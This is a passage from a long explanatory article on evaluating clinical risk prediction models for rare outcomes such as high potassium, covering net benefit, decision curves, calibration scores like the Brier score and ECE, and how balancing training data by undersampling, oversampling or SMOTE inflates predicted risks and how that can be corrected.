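A patient's true risk must be about 82% for the deflated model to predict 10%. Nobody in this population has a risk that high, so the model flags no one and misses all 240 cases, while the calibrated model misses 80. The deflated model's net benefit of 0 is higher than the inflated model's −294 only because staff fall back on the routine sample, as they would without a model. If staff relax their routine checks because the model gives everyone a low risk, patients are worse off than they would be without a model.

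A model that makes the smaller error of understating the odds five-fold flags only the 200 patients at highest risk, finding 100 cases and missing 140. Its net benefit of 89 per 10,000 patients beats both testing everyone and testing no one, so a reviewer who checks only for harm would pass it. But 60 of the missed patients would have been tested under the calibrated model. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues) argues that this also counts as clinical harm. It advises developers to consider recalibration whenever it could meaningfully improve a model's usefulness, even if the model already outperforms both default policies.

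### Decision curves

Doctors disagree about thresholds, so analysts usually calculate net benefit across a range of them and plot the result as a decision curve. These are three points on the curves for the invented patients, again per 10,000.

| Policy | Threshold 1% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 197 | 122 | 57 |
| Inflated model | 141 | −294 | −964 |
| Deflated model | 99 | 0 | 0 |
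| Test everyone | 141 | −844 | −3,943 |
| Test no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 1%, the deflated model becomes the harmful one. It flags 200 patients but misses 140 cases, so testing everyone would be better.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model beats testing no one exactly when its PPV is above the threshold, and beats testing everyone exactly when the event rate among the patients it does not flag is below the threshold. At a 10% threshold, the inflated model does worse than testing no one, because only 4.7% of the patients it flags have high potassium. At a 1% threshold, the deflated model does worse than testing everyone, because 1.4% of the patients it does not flag have high potassium.

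The range of thresholds plotted on a decision curve should come from the decision. In the prostate biopsy example by Vickers and colleagues, the curve stops at 20% because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk of aggressive cancer before a biopsy. At a 10% threshold, using their hypothetical model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. Deniz, Solar and colleagues (2026), in *Development and External Validation of Machine Learning Models for Ionized Calcium Estimation*, estimated which patients with low albumin also had low ionised calcium. They had no such range, and plotted the net benefit of ordering a confirmatory test at thresholds from 5% to 95%. They call the analysis exploratory because they had not decided beforehand how many needless tests they would accept to avoid one missed case. Their model showed no clear advantage over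 the ordinary total calcium result.

Statisticians disagree about how much chance matters when choosing between policies. Vickers and colleagues argue that confidence intervals are of little importance to the choice, just as a commuter should take the bus route with the shorter average time even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty. Hoessly's advice seems safer for rare abnormalities, because a test set may hold only a few dozen cases, and a curve that rises slightly above zero may reflect two or three flags that were correct by chance.

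### When miscalibration makes a model harmful

The invented example shows what can happen at a forty-fold error. For smaller errors, the main study is by Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*. They simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of prevalence (1%, 20% or 70%) and AUROC (from 0.57 to 0.998), and then distorted the true risks without changing the ranking. Miscalibration always lowered net benefit. Whether it made the model worse than a default policy depended on the direction of the error and on the threshold:

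| Error in the predicted risks | Where the model could be harmful |
|---|---|
| Too high overall | Thresholds above the prevalence (worse than treating no one) |
| Too low overall | Thresholds below the prevalence (worse than treating everyone) |
| Too extreme (slope below 1) | Both |
| Too close to the average (slope above 1) | Nowhere, though net benefit still fell |

When an outcome is rare, most thresholds worth considering are above its prevalence, so a model usually becomes harmful by overstating risk. Understating risk makes a model harmful in this sense only when the action has so little downside that the threshold falls below the prevalence. That may well be the case for a blood test but is unlikely for insulin.

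The effect was smaller when discrimination was better or the threshold was close to the prevalence. According to *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration in risks close to the treatment threshold. In the invented population, predicting 97.6% for patients whose true risk is 50% changes no decisions at a 10% threshold, because both are above it. All of the inflated model's extra false alarms come from patients whose true risk is 5% or less.

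The same pattern appears with real patients. Van Calster and Vickers built a model on 150 men treated for testicular cancer in Norway and tested it on 315 men in Indiana. It predicted whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy held only benign tissue, which surgery would not help. The nodes were benign in 52% of the Norwegian patients but only 27% of the American ones. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to a still respectable 0.77, but the calibration slope was 0.53. The model did worse than treating everyone as positive at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than treating everyone as negative between 65% and 90%. After recalibration, it no longer did worse than either policy.

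They also cite two comparisons by other researchers. The NICE Framingham heart calculator, which overstates risk, was harmful from around its traditional 20% threshold upwards. In a study of men referred for prostate biopsy, 40.7% of whom had cancer, the Sunnybrook model understated risk and was harmful at some thresholds below that rate, while the PCPT model overstated risk and was harmful at some thresholds above it. Sunnybrook ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, according to *Decision curve analysis*.

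Training on artificially balanced data does similar damage. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues trained ovarian cancer models this way, using data from a group of women, about 20% of whom had cancer. The models overstated risk so much that their net benefit was negative at thresholds of 30% and above.

Hoessly explains that a moderately calibrated model is never expected to do worse than either default policy, but this holds only for the patients as a whole. In the earlier example of 100 patients given a 10% risk, only one of the 50 without kidney disease had high potassium. At a 10% threshold, all 50 are tested, so finding that one case takes 49 needless tests, although a 10% threshold corresponds to accepting at most nine per case.

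### Is a good ranking enough?

A hospital could avoid this problem by using the model only to rank patients. The inflated model puts patients in the right order, so the hospital can ignore the percentages and use its own past results to move the cut-off. In the invented population, the right cut-off on the inflated scale is about 82%. The model then flags the same 500 patients as the calibrated model, finds the same 160 cases and has the same net benefit of 122.

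This argument is sound, and the statistical literature supports it. Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2024 guidance, describe expected cost, which is the lowest total cost any cut-off can achieve for given costs of false positives and false negatives. Distorting the probabilities doesn't change it as long as the ranking stays the same. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) plots an "upper envelope" decision curve, which is the best that a given ranking could achieve if its scores were perfectly calibrated. A hospital that sets its cut-off well reaches that curve at its chosen threshold. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) show in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that, for a single decision, a model only needs to put each patient on the correct side of the threshold and can otherwise be miscalibrated.

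To set the cut-off, the hospital needs the PPV of the patients just above it, not of all flagged patients. This means finding out how often patients with that particular score have high potassium, which amounts to calibrating the model at one point. If the hospital instead lowered the cut-off until the PPV of all flagged patients was just above 10%, it would flag the 1,000 patients in the invented population with a true risk of 5% or more. Their PPV is 18.5% because the patients at highest risk pull up the average, but 500 of the 1,000 have a risk of only 5% and should not be flagged. Including them reduces net benefit from 122 to 94.

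One point is enough if the hospital takes one action at one site, prevalence is stable, and nobody sees the percentage. Many alerts could meet these conditions. An emergency department might use a potassium model only to decide who has an ECG first, and Wynants and colleagues accept that fixed risk groups suit emergencies, where there is little time to deliberate. A ranking is also enough when capacity sets the limit. If a nurse has time for 20 extra blood tests on a shift, the tests should go to the 20 highest-ranked patients, whatever their scores.

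A single cut-off is not enough when a prediction guides several actions. A ward might add a potassium test to the next routine sample at a risk of 1%, order an urgent test at 10%, and prepare treatment at 50%. On the inflated scale, these thresholds are about 29%, 82% and 98%. To find them, the hospital would need enough past cases near each one, and its staff would be recalibrating much of the scale by hand.

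Patients and doctors also differ in how they weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary procedure. When Van Calster and colleagues' group asked clinicians in several countries at what risk they would recommend advanced surgery for a possible ovarian cancer, the reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with school-age children, who wants any dangerous prostate cancer found early, with an older man who would rather avoid a biopsy. A fixed cut-off applies the same trade-off to both men. To make the decision by his own priorities, each needs a predicted risk he can trust.

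The risk that goes with a given score can change when a model is used at a new site. Suppose the hospital moves its alert to an outpatient clinic where only 0.5% of patients have high potassium, and keeps the cut-off of 82%. Assume that scores are distributed the same way in both places among patients with high potassium, and also among those without it. A score of 82% meant a 10% risk on the wards but means a risk of about 2.2% in the clinic, so staff would do about 44 needless tests for each case found among patients with that score.

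The calibrated model would also overstate risk in the clinic, but the correction is simple arithmetic. The odds of high potassium in the clinic are about a fifth of those on the wards, so staff can multiply each patient's predicted odds by 0.2, or equivalently raise the cut-off from 10% to 35%. Flores and colleagues describe this adjustment and stress that it works only if the original scores are meaningful as probabilities. When the prevalence may vary, the model must therefore be calibrated across a range of risks, here 10% to 35%. A hospital that has checked only one point on the inflated scale can't tell which score corresponds to a 35% risk.

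Prevalence can differ even between similar hospitals. In the study by Deniz and colleagues, the two hospitals used the same models of analyser and the same entry criteria, but 82.5% of patients at one and 89.7% at the other had low ionised calcium, so the odds were almost twice as high at the second hospital.

Finally, clinicians often see the percentage itself. The inflated model gives 45% to patients whose true risk is 2%, and 91% to patients whose true risk is 20%. An alert with a well-chosen cut-off would correctly prompt an urgent test for the 20% group. But a doctor who reads 91% may give insulin before the result comes back, although four out of five of those patients have normal potassium.

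## Why do the usual scores miss miscalibration when the outcome is rare?

A hospital choosing a prediction model usually sees a few summary scores, which don't show the effect of each wrong probability. The most common is the AUROC, and some studies add the expected calibration error (ECE) or the Brier score. When the outcome is rare, all three can look good for a model that would mislead doctors. The invented population of 10,000 patients, whose true risks are known, shows how this happens.

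### How each score works

The AUROC is the share of pairs of one case and one non-case that the model ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. In the invented population, the 240 patients with high potassium and the 9,760 without it form about 2.3 million pairs. Just over half of these pairs include a patient from the lowest-risk group with normal potassium, and almost any sensible model ranks those pairs correctly.

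The AUROC also doesn't depend on prevalence. If the hospital had ten times as many patients with normal potassium, with the same spread of scores, the AUROC would stay at 0.92. But at the same cut-off, the calibrated model would flag 3,400 of them instead of 340, and its PPV would fall from 32% to 4.5%. Some researchers therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the average PPV as the cut-off drops to include more of the cases. A random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to the prevalence.

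The Brier score is the average of (p̂ − Y)² over all patients. A patient with a predicted risk of 3% adds 0.0009 if the potassium is normal and 0.94 if it is high. For a group of patients with a true rate r, who all have the predicted risk p̂, the average is

r(1 − r) + (p̂ − r)²

The term r(1 − r) comes from chance, and no model that gives the whole group one risk can remove it. The term (p̂ − r)² is the penalty for miscalibration, and squaring makes it tiny when risks are low. The deflated model predicts a risk of 0.13% for patients whose true risk is 5%, yet its penalty is only 0.0024.

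To compute the ECE, analysts sort the predictions into bins, often ten bins of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). In each bin they measure the gap between the average prediction and the observed share of patients with the outcome. They then average the gaps, weighting each by its number of patients:

ECE = sum over bins of (patients in bin / all patients) × |average prediction − observed share|

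These are the scores for the three invented models and for two "models" that ignore the patient altogether.

| Predictions | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Cases found at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.92 | 0.018 | 0 | 160 of 240 |
| Inflated model | 0.92 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 235 of 240 |
| Deflated model | 0.92 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0 of 240 |
| 2.4% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 of 240 |
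| 0% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0 of 240 |

The Brier score and the ECE detect the inflated model's miscalibration because it overstates the risk of thousands of patients. The deflated model's miscalibration is much harder to detect. Its ECE is an average error of about two percentage points, although it predicts 2.4% for patients whose true risk is 50%.

If a model understates risk in every bin, its ECE equals the prevalence minus the average prediction. The ECE therefore can't exceed the prevalence, which is small when the outcome is rare. At SickKids, where 0.9% of admissions had a potassium above 7, such a model would have an ECE of at most 0.009.

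### The no-skill baseline

A model that predicts the prevalence p for everyone has a Brier score of p(1 − p). That is 0.023 for the invented population and 0.22 for platelet counts below 150 in EHRSHOT, where 34% of results are low. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with this baseline. The calibrated model's score is 25% better than the baseline, and the deflated model's is no better than the baseline.

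Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, compared a network that looks for 14 findings on chest X-rays with a baseline that predicts each finding's prevalence for every image. The prevalences ranged from 0.2% to 17.5%. The network's average Brier score was 0.045 and its ECE was 0.018, which look excellent, but the baseline's Brier score was 0.047, so the network improved on it by only 4%. This was a student project with very small images, so it is weak evidence about radiology models in general, but predicting the prevalence gives a low Brier score for any rare finding.

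The network never gave 11 of the 14 findings a probability of 50% or more in any of the 12,000 test images. This isn't good evidence of miscalibration, though Nagarajan and Venkatapathy treat it as a failure, because a calibrated model of a rare outcome often never reaches 50% either. The network still ranked images better than chance for every finding.

Comparing a score with the baseline can also show that it is bad when it looks acceptable. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained risk models on ten clinical datasets, mainly to test resampling. One logistic regression, trained on unaltered data, predicted cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes and had a Brier score of 0.201. Only about 3% of the participants died of cardiovascular causes, so the baseline is about 0.03, and the model's score was roughly seven times as high. It might still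 pass as fair because predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25.

### Low blood glucose in intensive care

The largest dataset in the same study shows how much a Brier score can miss. It contains 3.66 million blood glucose readings from 208 American hospitals, and 1.85% of them were below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L). A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, predicted whether a patient's next reading would be low. These are its scores when trained on the unaltered data:

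| Score | Random forest | No-skill prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| PR-AUC | 0.22 | 0.0185 |
| Brier score | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Calibration intercept | −2.73 | – |
| Calibration slope | 0.11 | – |

The AUROC is high, the PR-AUC is about twelve times the random level, and the Brier score is about a tenth better than the baseline. But the calibration slope is 0.11, far worse than the 0.5 that made Model B so misleading.

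Andersen and colleagues do not state whether they fitted the intercept and slope in one regression or separately. They more likely used one, because an intercept of −2.73 with the slope fixed at 1 would mean that the model overstated the odds about fifteen-fold, which is hard to reconcile with its Brier score. If they used one regression, the true log-odds are −2.73 + 0.11 × the predicted log-odds. A prediction of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so the true log-odds are −2.49, which is a risk of about 8%.

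| Predicted risk | Risk implied by the intercept and slope |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 10% |

The model's percentages, taken literally, carry almost no information about the size of the risk. Errors in very high predictions would hardly change the Brier score, because such predictions are probably uncommon. If the forest had predicted a 90% chance of a low value for one reading in a thousand, and only 8% of those readings turned out low, it would have given about 3,700 confident warnings. More than nine in ten of them would have been false, yet they would add only 0.0007 to the Brier score.

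However, the table probably overstates the error in the highest predictions. A PR-AUC of 0.22 means that at some cut-offs more than 22% of the flagged readings are low, which couldn't happen if even a prediction of 99% meant a risk of only 10%. The likely explanation is that a random forest predicts exactly 0% when all its trees do. The log-odds of zero are infinite, so analysts must replace zeros with a tiny number, and many such values can flatten the fitted line.

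The line gives the overall rate of 1.85% only when the prediction is about 0.001%. So the slope shows that something is badly wrong with the scale, probably that many predictions are much too close to zero, but a doctor can't use it to interpret a 90% warning. For that, analysts need the observed rate among readings with predictions near 90%.

Another intensive care model in the study had a similar AUROC but was well calibrated. It used gradient boosting to predict death within 48 hours, which followed 4.6% of patient days. Its AUROC was 0.89, its slope 0.87 and its intercept −0.05.

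### How researchers score EHR foundation models

Researchers often judge EHR foundation models by discrimination alone. Guo and colleagues also reported expected calibration error, averaged over eight prediction tasks, for SickKids in Toronto and MIMIC in Boston. Gradient boosting machines trained at each hospital had an average error of 0.015 at SickKids and 0.016 in MIMIC. The Stanford foundation model had an average error of 0.005 at SickKids and 0.007 in MIMIC, and with further pretraining on local records these became 0.006 and 0.005.

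These averages all look small, but a comparison with each outcome's prevalence changes the picture.

| Outcome | Where | Prevalence | ECE, gradient boosting | ECE, Stanford model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium above 7 | SickKids | 0.9% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Potassium above 7 | MIMIC | 0.9% | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Platelets below 50 | SickKids | 1.9% | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Platelets below 50 | MIMIC | 3.1% | 0.019 | 0.002 |
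| Glucose below 3 | SickKids | 1.2% | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Glucose below 3 | MIMIC | 1.6% | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Sodium below 125 | SickKids | 0.2% | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | SickKids | 16.1% | 0.015 | 0.011 |

An ECE of 0.015 is a modest error for long hospital stays. For high potassium in MIMIC, the gradient boosting model's ECE of 0.017 was about twice the prevalence, so predicting 0% for everyone would have had a lower ECE. The model must also have overstated risk for some groups of patients, because a model that only understates risk can't have an ECE above the prevalence. For low sodium at SickKids, the ECE was about six times the prevalence.

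The study is therefore good evidence that the foundation model was better calibrated on average than gradient boosting, but much weaker evidence that its high predictions are right. Guo's team divided the roughly 5,700 patients in the SickKids test set into ten equal bins of about 570. If the model were perfectly calibrated in nine bins but predicted 10% in the top bin when the true rate was 5%, the ECE would be 0.005, the same as the foundation model's actual score for high potassium. A doctor who orders an urgent test at a predicted risk of 10% would then test many patients whose true risk is below that threshold.

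Chance also accounts for part of a small ECE. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that a perfectly calibrated model usually has a measured error above zero, because the rates in any finite sample differ slightly from the true rates. With about 50 cases of high potassium in the SickKids test set, half of them in the top bin, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.003. It is therefore hard to tell from an ECE of 0.005 whether a model is perfectly calibrated or has an error that matters.

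Bootstrapping, the usual way to express this uncertainty, makes the problem worse. Analysts draw new samples from the test patients, allowing repeats, and recompute the score for each sample. This resampling adds more random scatter, which tends to raise the ECE. For long stays at SickKids, the foundation model pretrained there had an ECE of 0.006, which was also the lower end of its 95% interval (0.006 to 0.017).

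A model that predicts roughly the prevalence for every patient can have a low ECE even if it barely separates patients with the outcome from those without it. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on the Stanford model's output using only two patients, one with the outcome and one without, and then corrected its predictions for the true outcome rate. At SickKids, its average AUROC was 0.60, only a little better than guessing, but its average ECE was 0.014. Gradient boosting trained on all the data had a slightly higher ECE, 0.015, and an AUROC of 0.855.

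### Changing the bins or the axes

Equal-width bins work badly for rare outcomes because nearly everyone ends up in the lowest bin. For the calibrated model in the invented population, that bin holds 9,500 of the 10,000 patients. Guo's team used equal-size bins, which each hold the same number of patients. With ten equal-size bins, the error in the deflated model is obvious, because the 1,000 patients it ranks as highest risk have an average predicted risk of 0.7% and an observed rate of 18.5%.

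But the improvement disappears once analysts average the bins, because the top bin counts for only a tenth of the total. The deflated model's ECE is 0.023 with either kind of bin. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, add that most equal-size bins contain almost no cases when the outcome is rare. The top bin is still too broad to guide decisions, since here it mixes patients with true risks of 5%, 20% and 50%.

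A calibration plot avoids the averaging, but ordinary axes crowd the low risks into one corner. On a log-odds scale, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are about equally far apart. The deflated model's forty-fold error then appears as a line parallel to the diagonal and is as easy to see at 0.1% as at 50%.

The stretched log-odds scale can also mislead. Predicting 0.003% for a true risk of 0.1% looks about as bad as predicting 2.4% for a true risk of 50%, but at a 10% testing threshold, only the second error causes patients to miss a test they need. Analysts can reduce this problem by marking the range of thresholds that doctors would use. The plot also can't show a bin without any cases, because the log-odds of zero are infinite.

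Lane recommends plotting each bin at its average prediction, because the middle of the bin can be far from the patients' predictions. In the calibrated model's lowest bin, the average prediction and the observed rate are both 0.8%. Plotting that bin at its middle, 5%, would make the model seem to overstate risk six-fold.

### Giving the high predictions more weight

Another option is to compute the ECE only for the highest predictions, say the top 5%. For those 500 patients in the invented population, the deflated model's average prediction is 1.3% and the observed rate is 32%, so the error is 0.31, compared with 0.023 over all patients. This suits a hospital that will act only on the highest-risk patients, but it leaves out the other 95%, who may include patients with falsely reassuring predictions. Strong and colleagues reject it for that reason. They were building a system that reads medical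 reports and passes the uncertain ones to a clinician, so the system needed well-calibrated probabilities for all reports.

They propose the Imbalanced ECE, which replaces each bin's weight with a mixture:

weight = (1 − γ) × (patients in bin / all patients) + γ × (1 / number of bins)

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary ECE, and with γ = 1 every bin counts equally, however few patients it holds. They used ten equal-width bins and γ = 0.3, and advise choosing a modest γ using separate data.

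The Imbalanced ECE is good for finding confident false alarms. Suppose a model is perfect except that it gives a 90% risk to 50 of 10,000 patients, only five of whom have high potassium. These 50 patients add 0.004 to the ordinary ECE and 0.027 to the Imbalanced ECE. But a single patient with normal potassium can add nearly as much to the Imbalanced ECE, about 0.026, if the predicted risk is 85% and no other patient is in the same bin.

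The Imbalanced ECE doesn't help with predictions that are too low. All of the deflated model's predictions fall in the lowest bin. If the nine empty bins count as zero, that bin's weight drops from 1 to 0.73, and the model's measured error falls from 0.023 to 0.017.

### Scoring the true cases separately

Patients with normal results dominate every average, but measuring the error in the true cases alone does not test calibration either. An analyst could average the distance between the predicted risk and 100% across all patients with high potassium. A large average error would not show that the model is miscalibrated for the patients who matter most, because even a calibrated model can give many of them low risks when the outcome is rare.

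This reasoning is wrong, and the invented population shows why.

| Model | Average predicted risk in the 240 cases | Error in cases | Error in non-cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 27% | 73 points | 2 points |
| Inflated | 79% | 21 points | 21 points |
| Deflated | 1% | 99 points | 0.1 points |

The calibrated model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, yet its error in the true cases is 73 percentage points, while the inflated model looks much better at 21. Averaging the errors for cases and non-cases still makes the inflated model look better, with a score of 21 points against 38 for the calibrated model.

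Calibration measures how often the outcome occurs among patients given a particular prediction. The separate score measures how high the predictions were for patients who had the outcome. When an outcome is rare, the prediction should often be low even for patients who have it. In the invented population, 80 of the 240 cases occur among 9,500 patients whose true risk is 5% or less. Nobody could have picked out these 80 in advance from the information the model had. A model could raise its predictions for them only by also raising its predictions for thousands of similar patients with normal potassium.

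Comparing predictions between cases and non-cases gives useful information about discrimination, not calibration. The calibrated model's average prediction is 27% in cases and 2% in non-cases, and a model with better inputs would separate the two groups further.

Doctors can check for falsely reassuring predictions by grouping patients by predicted risk and comparing the expected and observed number of cases in each group. The calibrated model gives 7,000 patients a risk below 1%. Their predicted risks add up to 15 cases, and 15 occur. The deflated model gives 9,800 patients a risk below 1%. Their predicted risks add up to about 4 cases, but 140 occur. This error barely affects the ECE and the Brier score.

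### How few patients are near the threshold

Every method that concentrates on high predictions has to work with small numbers. In the SickKids test set, the top 1% is only 57 patients. Suppose a bin contains 50 patients with an average predicted risk of 20%, and five of them, or 10%, have the outcome. The standard error of that observed rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.042

or about four percentage points. The simplest 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 2% to 18%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable with so few cases, gives 4% to 21%.

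The data therefore can't show whether the true risk is 20%, as predicted, or only 5%. At a threshold of 10%, a risk of 20% would justify the test and a risk of 5% would not. With 500 patients and 50 cases, the interval would narrow to between 8% and 13%, which would rule out 20% but still not show whether the patients' risk is above or below the threshold.

The low-risk part of the curve looks far more certain. If 5 of 5,000 patients have the outcome, the interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.23%, which is too narrow to see on an ordinary plot. But few doctors would act on risks that low, and the curve is least precise where most decisions happen. Lane recommends no cure, but an error bar on each point at least shows the imprecision.

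Large datasets can also seem more informative than they are. The 3.66 million glucose readings came from about 200,000 intensive care stays, an average of 18 per stay. Several low readings may come from one patient on one night, and treating them as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Analysts can avoid this by resampling whole patients instead of single readings in the bootstrap.

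### Stability over time

Most of these scores evaluate each prediction separately, but a patient's predicted risk may update every few minutes. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, by Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, introduces the CAREBench benchmark, which also measures how much the predicted risk fluctuates. It takes pairs of predictions made for one patient within ten minutes of each other, divides the change in risk by the time between them, and averages the results. A lower average means a steadier predicted risk.

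One of their tasks was to predict a potassium above 7 within the next hour, using EHRSHOT records. The network that ranked patients best, with an AUROC of 0.81, had a stability score of 0.022. Qwen3-32B, a general language model that was given the record but not trained on the task, had an AUROC of 0.72 and a stability score of 10.7, nearly 500 times higher. A doctor would see the predicted risk from Qwen3-32B swing without any matching change in the patient.

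Stability and calibration are separate properties, because a predicted risk can fluctuate and still be right on average at each moment, or stay steady and be wrong all day. One network in the benchmark had a stability score that rounded to zero, but predicting 2.4% for every patient at every hour would be just as steady. Keoliya and colleagues therefore report stability alongside discrimination, but they don't report calibration.

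## Why do models get rare risks wrong, and can the numbers be repaired?

The inflated model in the invented population overstated every patient's odds forty-fold. Real models make the same error when developers balance the training data so that a rare outcome looks as common as its absence. If the balancing was random, simple arithmetic removes most of the error. Overfitting, which happens when a model has too few cases to learn from, is harder to repair because it also makes the model worse at ranking patients by risk.

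### Four ways to balance the data

If 1% of patients have high potassium, a model that calls everyone normal is right 99% of the time. Many developers conclude that rarity itself is the problem and change the training data until cases and non-cases are equally common. They usually do this in one of four ways:

- Random undersampling keeps every case and discards non-cases at random.
- Random oversampling keeps everyone and duplicates cases at random.
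- SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, invents new cases that lie between real ones.
- Class weights leave the data alone but make an error on a case count for more during training.

SMOTE picks a real case xᵢ, finds its five nearest neighbours among the other cases, chooses one of them, xⱼ, and places the invented patient at a random point on the line between the two:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ between 0 and 1

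Suppose a patient with high potassium is on dialysis and has a creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 300 µmol/L, while the chosen neighbour is not on dialysis and has a creatinine of 200. With λ = 0.4, the invented patient has a creatinine of 260 and a dialysis value of 0.6, where 1 means on dialysis and 0 means not. Developers can round such values or use a variant of SMOTE for yes/no variables, but Andersen's team warns that unrealistic combinations may still distort what the model learns.

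*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34,416 works had cited the original SMOTE paper by November 2026, half of them from fields other than computer science.

### How balancing shifts the odds

Take all the patients whose records look the same and who therefore have the same true risk. Random resampling multiplies the cases among them by one factor and the non-cases by another, whatever their records say. If b is the prevalence, there are (1 − b)/b non-cases for every case, so making the two groups equal multiplies the odds by that ratio:

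odds after balancing = true odds × (1 − b)/b

For EHRSHOT's potassium results, b is 2.44% and the ratio is 40. Suppose a developer balances training data with this mix, and 1,000 of the results come from patients with a true risk of 5%. These include 50 high results and 950 normal ones. Undersampling keeps one normal result in 40, which leaves 50 high and about 24 normal, a rate of 68%. Oversampling gives 2,000 high and 950 normal, which is also 68%. With a class weight of 40, each high result counts as 40 results in the training error, and the model again learns 68%. This rate is correct for the balanced data but far above the 5% risk these patients have on the ward.

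On the log-odds scale, balancing adds ln 40 (3.69) to every patient's prediction. In a logistic regression, this raises the constant w₀ and changes the other weights only by chance. The calibration slope therefore stays near 1, the calibration intercept drops to about −3.69, and the AUROC stays the same.

Dividing the odds by the same ratio reverses the shift. If p is the probability from the balanced model, the corrected probability is

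p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − b)/b)

| Probability from the balanced model | Corrected, prevalence 2.44% | Corrected, prevalence 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 18% | 8% |
| 99% | 71% | 47% |

When a balanced model predicts 50%, the patient's risk is only average. At the prevalence of severe hyperkalaemia in Toronto, even a prediction of 99% means an actual risk slightly below 50%.

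*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a correction of this kind. In its simulations and its analysis of the International Stroke Trial, logistic regression and tree-based models trained on balanced data were very poorly calibrated. The correction generally improved their calibration without changing the AUROC. It requires only the true prevalence, which is known from the data before balancing. The formula is exact only for random resampling, because SMOTE's synthetic patients are not copies of real ones.

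### Does the theory match real models?

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested balancing on simulated training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients with 3 to 24 predictors. They fitted logistic regressions with and without balancing and repeated each of 24 set-ups 2,000 times. With balancing, the calibration intercepts fell about as far as the formula predicts.

| Prevalence | Intercept predicted by the formula | Median intercept after balancing |
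|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts lay between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it, especially when there were few cases. The team's ovarian cancer models, trained on data in which 19% of the women had cancer, also fit the theory. The formula predicts an intercept of −1.44, and the models' intercepts were between −1.32 and −1.50.

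Those results cover only logistic regression. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to several machine learning methods. In every scenario, the models trained without balancing were calibrated at least as well as the balanced ones. The balanced models overestimated risk.

Andersen and colleagues then studied 605,842 real patients in ten datasets, with prevalences from 1.9% to 34.9%. They invited the developers of published models to retrain their models, changing only the balance of the training data. The median change in AUROC was a fall of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080, which is a lot for a rare outcome, since predicting 4% for everyone at a prevalence of 4% gives a Brier score of only 0.038.

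Their results also allow a test of the formula on real data. These are the intercepts for five of the models:

| Outcome and model | Prevalence | Predicted | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
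| Surviving sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | +2.53 | +2.53 | +2.54 | +2.54 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

Undersampling moved all five models about as far as the formula predicts. The sepsis model moved upwards because it predicts survival, which is common, so balancing the classes made survival look less likely than it was.

Oversampling and SMOTE sometimes shifted the predictions of tree-based models much less. This is probably because a flexible tree can isolate a case in its own branch, which predicts 100% whether it holds one copy of the case or forty. Duplicates then have little effect on predictions for new patients. For example, the random forest for low blood glucose in intensive care had an intercept of −2.73 without balancing and −2.68 with oversampling. The correction formula would overcorrect such a model, so a developer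 has to estimate the shift from data.

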